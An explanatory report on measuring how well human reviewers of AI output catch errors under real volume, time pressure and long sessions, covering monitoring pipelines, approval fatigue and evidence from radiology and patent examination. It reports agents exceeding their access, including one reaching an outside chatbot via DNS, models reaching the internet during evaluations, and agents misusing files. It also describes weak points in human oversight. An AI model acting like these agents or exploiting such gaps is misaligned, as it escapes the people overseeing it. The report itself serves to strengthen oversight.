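# Testing Human Reviewers of AI Output Under Realistic Volume and Time Pressure

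## What human review of AI output is meant to catch, and how it is measured

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has written, has done or is about to do, and decides whether to accept it. This reviewer might be a lawyer reading a contract that a chatbot drafted, a programmer supervising a coding agent, or a security analyst going through the records of many agents at once. Each thing the reviewer must decide on is called an item. Lawmakers and companies rely heavily on this kind of review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight as a primary way of reducing risk, and that companies selling chatbots advise users to check the answers. They add that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable.

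An organisation that lists human review among its safeguards is making a claim about the share of errors its reviewers stop, even if it never states a figure. Often the only evidence for that claim is a short test in which reviewers had plenty of time and plenty of errors to find, and sometimes there was no test. A short test of this kind can't show whether reviewers do just as well or much worse on an ordinary day with four hundred items in the queue.

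### Drafts, commands and flags

The most familiar kind of review is checking a finished output. For example, a software developer reads a change that an AI agent made to the company's code, looking for bugs, security holes and hallucinations (fabricated content presented as fact), and either merges it or sends it back. This is now routine. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merges. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers fell back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. A developer who does that will miss any problem the tests miss.

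An agent can also do damage before there is any finished output to read. It may delete files, leak private data or make an unauthorised payment. Many agents therefore pause for approval before they act. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can display a permission prompt before it runs a command, and the user allows or refuses it. The command might list a folder's contents or delete them. Users approve nearly all of these prompts. The newsletter writer mvidmar found two approval rates in posts that Anthropic published on the same day, 97% in one and 93% in the other. An approval rate is evidence about the reviewers only once someone knows which commands were dangerous. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them.

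Large AI companies run far too many agents for anyone to approve each step, so they also use monitors, which are AI models that read transcripts of agents' actions and flag suspicious ones. People then examine the flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning and decide what to do about it, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. OpenAI disclosed one such case in September 2026, in which an agent had used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours.

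A reviewer of flagged transcripts sees errors only after they have happened and can only limit the damage. The reviewer also sees only the transcripts that a software monitor flags. The reviewer's catch rate therefore differs from the end-to-end miss rate, which is the share of all errors missed by either the monitor or the reviewer.

### Counting misses and false alarms

The catch rate is the share of faulty items that reviewers stop or correct, and the miss rate is the share they let through. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that reviewers wrongly stop or change. The base rate is the share of all items that contain an error.

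A catch rate is easy to inflate, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. To avoid this problem, researchers who study detection in radiology, airport screening and psychology laboratories use signal detection theory, which measures how well people distinguish faulty items from sound ones separately from how readily they reject items.

In this model, each item gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. For sound items, these impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For faulty items, they follow the same curve shifted upwards by a distance d', called the sensitivity. The reviewer objects whenever the impression exceeds a cutoff, set at a distance k above the centre of the curve for sound items.

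Now let z be the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The false alarm rate is the part of the "sound" curve above the cutoff, which means that z(false alarms) = −k. The catch rate, or hit rate in the theory's vocabulary, is the part of the "faulty" curve above the cutoff, so z(hits) = d' − k. Subtracting removes the cutoff:

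d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The criterion, c, is the height of the cutoff measured from the midpoint between the two curves, k − d'/2. In terms of the observed rates this is

c = −0.5 [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

At c = 0, the reviewer is as likely to miss a given faulty item as to object to a given sound one. A reviewer with a higher c requires more evidence before objecting, and so raises fewer false alarms but misses more faulty items.

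In an invented example of how the measures work together, 100 of 10,000 items contain errors. In a calm test, reviewers have few items, ample time and frequent errors to find, and they know they are being tested. They catch 90% of errors, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Under the load of real work, they catch 60%, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The table applies each pair of rates to the same 10,000 items.

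| | Rates from the calm test | Rates under load |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms, of 9,900 sound items | 495 | 99 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.93 | 2.58 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.18 | 1.04 |
| Correct decisions, of all 10,000 | 94.95% | 98.61% |

For the calm column, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.05) is −1.645. For the load column, the corresponding values are 0.253 and −2.326. In each column, d' is the first value minus the second, and c is minus half their sum.

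Misses quadruple, although the reviewers have lost only a little of their ability to tell good items from bad. If only the criterion had changed, with d' still at 2.93, they would have missed about 33 errors, compared with about 13 if only sensitivity had fallen. So most of the increase comes from reviewers objecting less readily. A manager can lower the criterion by making it easier to object, for instance by no longer penalising people who hold up sound work, though false alarms will increase. Lost sensitivity is harder to restore, and doing so probably takes more time per item or better information.

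The last row of the table shows that overall accuracy, the most common summary figure, can mislead. It rises under load because sound items outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1 and reviewers approve more of the sound ones. A reviewer who approved all 10,000 items without reading them would score 99%.

The two measures describe a pattern of decisions, and different behaviour can produce similar patterns. Suppose the calm reviewers judge exactly as before but approve a random third of the items without opening them. Their catch rate falls to 60%, the same as in the load column, while their false alarm rate falls only to 3.3%. The formulas then give a d' of about 2.09 and a c of about 0.79, as if the reviewers had become much less discerning and somewhat more cautious about objecting, when they have only skipped a third of the work. A record of which items they opened would reveal this, but d' and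 c can't.

### How a calm test differs from a day's work

Real review differs from a calm test most obviously in volume. A calm test might hold forty items, whereas Mitchell and colleagues describe people overseeing agents whose intermediate steps and outputs arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Pistillo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents generated 130 billion tokens (fragments of text), which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full time. In practice, people read samples or summaries, so a test in which they read every item in full does not measure the work they do.

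Reviewers can face time pressure even when the volume of output is low. According to Anthropic figures that Pistillo and colleagues quote, Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. The work visibly stops while a reviewer reads carefully, which creates a pressure that a volunteer in an unhurried test doesn't feel.

Tests are also usually short. Detection can decline over a long stretch of checking, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement, and a twenty-minute test may end before the decline begins. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to rotate their overseers and train them to recognise signs of fatigue.

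The base rate of errors in a test affects how often a reviewer's objections are right. Test designers have good reason to include many errors, because at a base rate of 1%, a reviewer has to go through about 5,000 items to see 50 faulty ones. But consider the calm reviewers from the example, who catch 90% of faulty items and wrongly flag 5% of correct ones. If half of the items are faulty, about 95% of their objections are right. If 1% are faulty, only about 15% are right, and the rest hold up a colleague for nothing. Reviewers might naturally start letting things go. Research on visual search does find that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect.

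A test participant has one task, whereas the user of an agent, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, is trying to get their own work done while also granting permissions, checking the agent's choices and anticipating problems. Repeated prompts lead to what they call approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that organisations assign oversight only when they also provide the time, training, authority and expertise that make intervention meaningful. A calm test can temporarily provide all four to reviewers who may lack some of them in their usual work.

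Finally, people who know they are being tested expect to find errors. Pistillo and colleagues favour tests in which the tester slips known errors in among the items and counts the misses. But they caution that these tests plausibly overstate real-world detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. They cite a 2019 US government report on covert testing of airport security in support.

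Some of these differences may make reviewers look worse in a test than they are on the job. A paid volunteer judging unfamiliar code may well do worse than the developer who maintains it, and people who see the same sort of item daily get practice that no brief test provides. Finding out how well reviewers do on the job requires a load test, which reproduces the job's volume, time limits, session length and base rate.

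### How little reaches a person

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01% of internal agent activity at the companies building the most capable AI systems reaches dedicated human safety review. They infer from OpenAI's March 2026 account of its monitoring that the company escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of coding agents' runs for review.

They cite Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes the oversight of agents as one of its three measurements, for the rate at which monitors flag transcripts, roughly one or two in every thousand. They cite Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for the number of transcripts that people read, on the order of 50 a week. The monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, so staff read about one in 2,000 of those flagged. The flag rate implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts,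 so people review 0.00005% to 0.0001% of all activity, at most a hundredth of the 0.01% ceiling. These numbers cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

Reviewing only a tiny share of transcripts is not in itself a sign of bad review. If the monitors sort well, most transcripts contain nothing that a person needs to see, and a team can presumably read fifty a week with care, although a surge of flags would make that harder. The earlier, automated steps may be the weak point. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the fifty come from automated filtering and AI-written summaries, so a reviewer's judgement depends on software having picked the right transcripts and summarised them accurately. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similarly layered system, with activation probes (detectors that work on a model's internal signals), a model-based reviewer,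 an investigative agent and an automated investigation, all before the human response.

GovAI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitoring software with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain a harmful action. Apollo Research planted failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts to measure what two automated reviewers, one from each company, miss. Pistillo and colleagues write that nobody has yet run, or publicly shared, a comparable test of the people who review the monitors' output. They quote Anthropic's admission in the *Risk Report* that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps", and they note that OpenAI's March account lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. OpenAI's October page describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic,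 and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the system), but it doesn't identify any of these as a test of the human reviewers.

The nearest published figure comes from an Anthropic experiment that mvidmar reports, in which human review by 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Deciding whether a command should run is a different task from judging a monitor's flag, and a trained analyst with a week to read fifty transcripts might do far better.

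## Recording the conditions reviewers work in

The first step, before building a load test, is to write a short profile of the real work, using the review tool's logs and some time spent watching people use it. A team leader's estimate isn't an adequate substitute, since it probably describes a normal day and leaves out the bad ones.

### What goes into the profile

The profile starts with volume, the number of items each reviewer decides per hour, at the median and at the peak. It also records how many items are waiting, how old the oldest one is, how long reviewers work without a break and how often they are interrupted.

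Active time per item, the time a reviewer spends looking at it, is harder to measure. A tool can record when someone opens an item, when they decide, and whether they scroll or type in between. But a developer might open a code change in the browser, read it in a separate editor for fifteen minutes, then return to the browser to enter a decision, and the tool would record only twenty seconds. Watching a few reviewers work for an afternoon should reveal problems like this.

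The base rate of errors is even harder to record. Counting only the errors reviewers catch gives too low a figure, because it leaves out the ones they miss. To estimate those, someone has to slowly recheck a random sample of approved items.

Suppose a team reviews 240 items a day and stops 12, of which 6 turn out to be faulty. A recheck of 300 approved items finds 3 more errors, or 1%. At that rate, about 2.3 of the 228 items approved each day are faulty, which makes 8.3 faulty items in 240, a base rate of about 3.5%. A first estimate of the catch rate is therefore 6 out of 8.3, or 72%. This estimate is rough because the recheck found only 3 errors. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among approved items runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 48% to 93%, even if the recheck missed nothing.

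Finally, the profile should state what reviewers see when they decide, and whether they have switched the prompts off.

### The arithmetic of the queue

Three reviewers with six productive hours each have a total of 3 × 6 × 60 = 1,080 minutes a day. If 240 items arrive each day, they have 4.5 minutes per item. If careful reading takes 6 minutes per item, they can review 180 items a day, so either the backlog grows by 60 a day or they read less carefully.

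*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where mistakes are costly, gives a formula for the backlog:

Q(t+1) = max(0, Q(t) + A(t) − K)

Here Q(t) is the review time required to clear the backlog at the start of day t, A(t) is the review time required for that day's new items, and K is the review time available per day. In the example, A is 240 × 6 = 1,440 minutes and K is 1,080, so Q grows by 360 minutes a day. After ten working days, 600 items are waiting, and a new item waits more than three working days before anyone opens it. A fourth reviewer would raise K to exactly 1,440, leaving no spare time to cover for illness.

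The "max(0, ...)" is there because reviewers can't save idle time for later. If 120 items arrive on Monday and 240 on Tuesday, the average is 180, which is just what three reviewers can handle. But on Monday they run out of work with 360 minutes left, and on Tuesday they finish 60 items behind. A profile that gives only the average would show neither the idle time nor the backlog.

The formula also assumes that people keep taking six minutes per item however long the queue gets, which seems optimistic. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that checks AI drafts and finds that when attention runs short, a rational reviewer would pass more low-risk and medium-risk drafts unchecked and spend less effort even on some of the riskier ones. In the running example, the team might read 180 items carefully and pass the other 60 unchecked. If careful reading catches 90% of errors and the 60 are a random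 selection, the team catches 67.5% of all errors. If reviewers can tell which items are safest to skip, the team will catch more.

The mean time per item is 4.5 minutes and no backlog appears, whether reviewers read every item a bit faster or skip a quarter of the items entirely. The profile therefore needs to include the spread of reading times as well as the average.

Skipped items can also create work later. In the same model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if review time plus the expected time spent fixing missed errors is less than the time the task would take by hand. Suppose review takes 6 minutes, 3% of items carry an error that reviewers miss, and each missed error takes two hours to fix. Fixing errors adds an average of 3.6 minutes per item, bringing the total to 9.6 minutes. If the task takes 10 minutes by hand, the AI saves only 0.4 minutes per item.

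### When a surge arrives

A sudden incident can overwhelm a team that copes well in an ordinary week. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. Clearing them would take about two years, and the agents might keep causing damage and setting off more flags in the meantime. They propose separately measuring the delays from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. A surge of flags would mainly lengthen the delay between flag and review.

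However, people currently review 50 a week, which may be well below what they could manage in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could plausibly review faster, though they doubt it would be enough. Knowing the active time each item takes would help settle this. If a flag takes half an hour, 5,000 of them take 2,500 hours, and twenty people working six hours a day would finish in about 21 working days. If a flag takes a full day to investigate, two years could be realistic for a small team.

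Some surges in volume are too large for any human team to review. After finding that its models had reached the internet during evaluations, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first scan flagged 9.2 million, and the company used Claude to review them.

### Seven months of code review

Most organisations have no record of how their reviewers change over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, built one from public data on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. They compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half.

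The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The remaining reviews weren't all rejections, because reviewers on GitHub can also leave comments without a verdict. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues also sorted the reviews into ten groups by how experienced the reviewer was at that point. From the first group to the last, comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Overall, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% didn't change.

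Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

1. Reviewers learned from experience that the agents' code deserved more trust.
2. Reviewers had a growing backlog, so pull requests waited longer and the pressure eventually ended in approval.
3. Approving became a habit, and reviewers looked less closely after a run of good experiences.

They favour the third explanation, combined with a growing workload. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that a reviewer who had simply come to trust the code would approve more of it but still inspect it as closely as before.

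This argument seems weaker than they suggest. Review comments often point out problems, so better code should attract fewer comments even from a reviewer who reads every line. Reviews that approve a change also probably contain fewer comments than reviews that ask for revisions, in which case the two measures would move together anyway.

The comparison with code written by people has a similar weakness. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of human ones in the same repositories. By June, the approval rate for agents was 10 percentage points higher than the rate for humans. This change makes it unlikely that reviewers were becoming more lenient about all code, but improvements in the agents would have the same effect, and all four of the study's main agents received updates during 2025.

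Two other checks count somewhat against the idea that the work got easier or better. The typical pull request didn't get any smaller. And when Yu and colleagues predicted approvals from both a reviewer's experience and the calendar date, nearly all the predictive power came from experience. If the agents had generally improved, the date should have helped predict approvals too. But experience and date rise together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate.

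The main gap is that the study has no measure of code quality over time, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Without one, more approvals and fewer comments could mean that reviewers were missing more errors or that there were fewer errors to find. Regularly rechecking a random sample of approved changes would help considerably in telling these apart.

The rise from 3.9 to 13.5 hours doesn't answer the question either, because it is measured from when the pull request opens and includes time when nobody is looking at it. In the queue example, a team that lets its backlog grow for two weeks takes more than three working days to get to an item but still reviews it carefully for six minutes. A team that skips a quarter of its items answers everything the same day, so it looks much better when judged by time to review.

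### Approved, or never asked

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 93% approval rate for permission prompts. Reviewers with that approval rate can differ widely in how many dangerous commands they catch. For example, two teams could each see 1,000 prompts, 20 of them for dangerous commands, and each refuse 70. If the first team refused 18 of the dangerous commands and the second refused 2, their catch rates would be 90% and 10%, even though both approved 93% of prompts.

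Comparing how users of the same tool treat different kinds of request gives a better clue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users refuse only 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, so they are clearly willing to say no. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for commands as a sign that many people approve them by reflex. That may well be right, but people can also reject a plan because they would prefer a different one, and they have few reasons to prefer one command over another when it only lists files.

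An approval rate also covers only the prompts that people see. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, and that 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Most of those rules covered programs such as Python that can run almost any code, so they were nearly as broad as having no prompts. The Decoder, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users fully auto-approve about 20% of their sessions and that experienced users do so more often.

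For a claim about human review, how often reviewers see an approval prompt matters at least as much as how carefully they read. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of dangerous commands when they see a prompt, but a quarter of sessions have no prompts. If dangerous commands are equally common in both kinds of session, reviewers catch only 45% of them overall.

The profile also needs a date. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have by default sent commands to an automated check instead of a person, so a profile from July would describe a job that many of those users no longer do.

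Logs can show that someone approved a command in one second but not why, so it helps to ask reviewers too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 107 others about permission requests. In the survey, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to save time.

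Incident reports show something similar. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, mostly from GitHub, of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Confirmed harm occurred in 158 of them, and the rest described ways to attack an agent or weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, then checked its work.

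They judged that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to make a decision. Six reports fall into both groups. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. Looking at the prompt for longer wouldn't show a reviewer what that code does, so the profile should record what people see as well as how long they look.

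These numbers can't give a miss rate, because people rarely post online about reading a prompt and refusing it, and nobody knows how many harmless sessions there were for the 290 reports. But the numbers do suggest that a test of attentive reviewers wouldn't cover many of the failures, because nobody was reviewing.

### Which indicators to log

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each item, how often reviewers escalate an item or override the AI's decision, and how many seeded errors (known errors planted among the items) they detect. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) compares the override rate with the AI's measured error rate. Ghanem argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes isn't really reviewing.

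A lack of overrides is stronger evidence of missed errors when the reviewer has seen more items. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that a batch of 50 items contains no errors, in which case a perfect reviewer would override nothing. For 240 items, the chance is below 1%, so a reviewer with no overrides has probably missed errors.

Comparing the override rate with the AI's error rate can also put an upper limit on the catch rate. If the AI is wrong on 2% of items and reviewers override 0.5%, they can't be catching more than a quarter of its errors, even if every override is correct. If they override 2%, the comparison sets no limit, because they could be catching all of the errors or none of them. The calculation only works if someone has measured the AI's error rate on the same kind of items without relying on the reviewers to find the errors.

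| Indicator | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per hour, median and peak | Whether there is enough time for careful reading | How reviewers divide that time between items |
| Active time per item | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the item | Whether a long gap was reading or lunch |
| Queue length and age | Overload, if reviewers refuse to rush | Overload that reviewers deal with by skimming |
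| Escalation rate | Changes in how often reviewers ask for a second opinion | Whether they escalate the right items |
| Override rate against the AI's error rate | The highest possible catch rate | Whether the overrides are correct |
| Long runs of approvals | Whose decisions to recheck first | Carelessness, since long runs are normal when errors are rare |
| Share of sessions with prompts off | How much work no person reviews | How dangerous that work is |

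Some of these indicators become unreliable once reviewers know that a manager is watching them. If the organisation sets a minimum reading time, for instance, reviewers can leave an item open while they answer email.

Logs are more useful when an organisation can compare them with errors discovered later. *Flow-by-Flow* recommends plotting daily workload against missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals for each type of task, then keeping the workload below the point where errors start to rise. This could give a first estimate of an operating limit without a special test. But busy days may also bring different work, such as rushed changes before a release, so a rise in errors isn't necessarily due to tired or hurried reviewers. A busy day will also look safe on the plot if nobody ever discovers the errors that reviewers missed.

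## How volume, deadlines and long sessions change accuracy

Researchers in radiology, airport security and patent examination, where people checked large volumes of material long before AI, have also had to separate the effects of a heavy workload from the effects of differences in the work itself.

Studies of human reviewers cover three pressures: less time per item, more items per shift, and longer sessions without a break. These usually occur together. A radiologist who reads twice as many scans in a nine-hour shift also has half as long for each. But the remedies differ, since a break doesn't help a reviewer who has ninety seconds to read a ten-page contract. It's therefore worth separating the effects as far as the evidence allows.

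### Less time per item

Eye-tracking studies of radiologists suggest why time matters. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes three ways of missing something in a scan. The radiologist may never look at it, may look at it for less than about half a second, or may look at it for a long time and still decide that it's harmless. Researchers have traditionally thought these errors about equally common. Extra time should help with the first two, but it won't do much for a reviewer of AI output who reads a faulty line carefully and believes it.

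A simple model shows what this does to the catch rate. Suppose a reviewer would recognise 90% of errors on coming across them, and comes across each one at random, after two minutes on average. The share caught after t minutes is then

catch rate = 0.9 × (1 − e^(−t/2))

This gives 90% at twelve minutes, 86% at six, 70% at three and 47% at one and a half. Cutting the time from twelve minutes to six lowers the figure by only 4 percentage points, while cutting it from six to three lowers it by 16. We would therefore learn almost nothing about performance at three minutes from a calm test that allows twelve minutes per item. Experiments with chest X-rays have found a curve that flattens in a similar way. Radiologists miss more cancers when they see the image for a second or less, but do about as well with four seconds as with unlimited time.

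Reviewers also choose when to stop looking. In *Time on Task Effects during Interactive Visual Search*, Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues describe a model in which a person checks one object after another until they find a target or reach a "quitting threshold" and give up. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) write in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* that the decision to stop can depend on how long the person has already spent and on mistakes in earlier searches. Wolfe compares this decision to picking berries, where the best strategy is to leave a bush once it yields less than the average bush in the field. A reviewer with a long queue might do the same, although Wolfe leaves open whether radiologists do.

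The most direct experiment on speed was small. Five radiologists read 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 60 at about twice that speed. Major misses rose from 6 (10% of scans) to 16 (27%), and four of the five did worse. If the scans are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 3 to 30 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin object that many studies of this question use few radiologists and scans, and that people then apply the results to all of radiology.

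Short experiments may also understate the harm. In another experiment, nearly all the radiologists managed to report in half their usual time, but they said they couldn't have kept it up.

Records of ordinary work are less clear. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison of scans reported with and without discrepancies. Radiologists spent an average of 25.8 minutes on the 27 CT scans with discrepancies and 25.0 minutes on the others. For 30 X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. With so few scans, and times that varied by about 16 minutes, the comparison could only have detected a large difference. Difficult scans probably take longer and are easier to get wrong, which would hide any harm from rushing.

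Patent examiners provide a much larger sample, and their task is closer to reviewing AI output, since they read long technical documents and decide whether to approve them. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied the US Patent and Trademark Office, which gives senior examiners fewer hours per application than junior ones. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports their finding that, across 1.4 million applications, examiners at the senior GS-14 grade had a grant rate 29% higher than those at the junior GS-7 grade. Frakes and Wasserman argue that doubling examination times would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

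The 19-point figure is a projection, since the office hasn't doubled anyone's time. Senior examiners also have more experience, so time may not explain the whole difference between the grades. An extra grant is a missed error only if the patent is invalid, so the grant rate, like the approval rates for AI agents' commands, doesn't show how many errors reviewers missed.

Even so, the mechanism that Frakes and Wasserman propose should worry anyone who relies on human approval. The patent office presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner has to find and state a reason to refuse it. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, and one who runs out of time without finding a reason is expected to grant the patent.

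Airport screeners have a safer default. Donnelly and colleagues note that a screener may reject a bag just because they can't be certain it's safe, and a colleague then usually searches it by hand. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) found that screeners sent slightly fewer bags for a hand search and spotted fewer threats when they were getting through images faster. Given the safer default, time pressure might have been expected to cause more false alarms instead of the extra misses it causes among examiners. A developer reviewing a code change before a release is probably in a worse position than a screener or an examiner, because approving the change finishes the job and refusing it creates more work.

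### More items per shift

In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) searched a US teaching hospital's quality records for mistakes by neuroradiologists, who read scans of the brain and spine. They found 643 errors between 2014 and 2020. The error rate was 1.34 per 1,000 scans on shifts of up to 19 scans, 1.88 on shifts of 20 to 28, and 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90. The paper reports the last rate as 226% higher than the first, but it is 126% higher, or 2.26 times as high. Above 90 scans the rate fell to 2.07, which Ivanovic and colleagues attribute to the small number of such shifts.

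The number of errors per shift rises even faster than the error rate per scan, because busy shifts also contain more scans. At these rates, a radiologist reading 19 scans a shift would make a recorded error about once every 39 shifts, while a radiologist reading 78 would make one about every four shifts.

However, the records include only errors noticed when a colleague corrected a report or when the hospital's system picked three scans at random for a second look. They show errors in 0.24% of scans, while Ivanovic and colleagues cite published estimates of 2% to 6% for major errors in radiology, so the records may contain a tenth of the real total or less. Comparing busy and quiet shifts is valid only if errors were equally likely to be noticed on both. The researchers also picked the cutoffs that best separated high and low error rates in this dataset, which tends to exaggerate the differences.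 But they suggest that busy shifts may contain more simple scans, which would mean that volume affects equally difficult scans more than the results show.

Medical Xpress (2023) describes a study that matched each neuroradiology scan that had an error with up to two error-free scans of the same type, read by the same radiologist. This study also linked errors to higher volume, and because it compared each radiologist with themselves, the link can't be explained by careless radiologists happening to work the busiest shifts. Its measure of reading time was less convincing because it counted all the minutes since the radiologist finished the previous report, including any spent on the phone.

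The main comparison in a much bigger study doesn't support the same conclusion, though it appears to. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* covers 2.9 million scans read in 2015 by a company whose radiologists work remotely, and reports 4,294 major discrepancies. Shifts with at least one major discrepancy averaged 119 scans, compared with 68 for all shifts.

That sounds like strong evidence that busy radiologists are less accurate. But a shift with more scans has more chances to contain an error, even if the radiologist's accuracy never changes. If every scan carried the same small risk, the average volume of the shifts with errors would be roughly

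mean + variance / mean = 67.6 + 60.24² / 67.6 ≈ 121

The observed average was 119, so the radiologists could have been just as accurate on busy shifts as on quiet ones. An organisation that compares days with an incident to days without one will have the same problem.

In the study, errors occurred nine hours into the shift on average and peaked between ten and twelve hours. If radiologists on twelve-hour shifts worked at a steady pace and with steady accuracy, their errors would occur six hours in on average. Fatigue is a natural explanation, though a late rush of scans would have the same effect.

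Evidence from night shifts doesn't show a simple link between tiredness and errors either. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior staff corrected 25.1% of the emergency reports that 14 junior radiologists wrote by day and 21.9% of those they wrote at night, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Night cases may have been easier, or the senior staff may have been tired too.

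### Long sessions in the laboratory

The idea that attention fades during a long watch comes from the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment that followed. The psychologist Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock for two hours and report when its hand, which normally moved one position at a time, jumped two. They detected fewer of the jumps after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

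Hundreds of later studies have examined this vigilance decrement. In laboratory tasks, it tends to be largest when events come quickly and when people must compare each event with a standard from memory. Checking whether an agent's command fits the user's original instructions is somewhat like making that comparison from memory.

Psychologists disagree about the cause of the decline. Resource theory holds that sustained attention uses up a limited supply of mental resources, so a faster pace should bring a steeper decline. Underload theory attributes the decline to boredom, so it should be steepest when little is happening. More recently, Rubinstein proposed that people conserve energy by working faster and flagging items less often. If that's right, they should find fewer targets, raise fewer false alarms and take less time.

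Rubinstein's prediction fits the experiments on searching images fairly well. Godwin and colleagues had 695 people search simulated baggage for 20 or 30 minutes, with a threat in one bag in five. As the session went on, they answered faster and said "absent" more often. Buser and colleagues cite a laboratory study of professional screeners in which hits, false alarms and response times all fell after the first of four hours. In signal detection terms, the screeners' criterion rose, with little sign that their sensitivity fell.

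Results for medical images are mixed. AuntMinnie reports on a reanalysis of five sets of test readings, in which radiologists' detection fell over the session in two sets and they got better at clearing healthy cases in two. Sets of 27 to 50 mammograms showed no decline. The largest effect came from a set of 100 chest CT scans, which had a time limit per case.

### A million mammograms

In England, two specialists read each screening mammogram, usually in batches of about 35 women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested a simple way to counter a vigilance decrement. If both specialists read a batch in the same order, they'll both be tired when they reach the last woman. If one starts from the other end, each will be fresh for the mammograms the other reads when tired.

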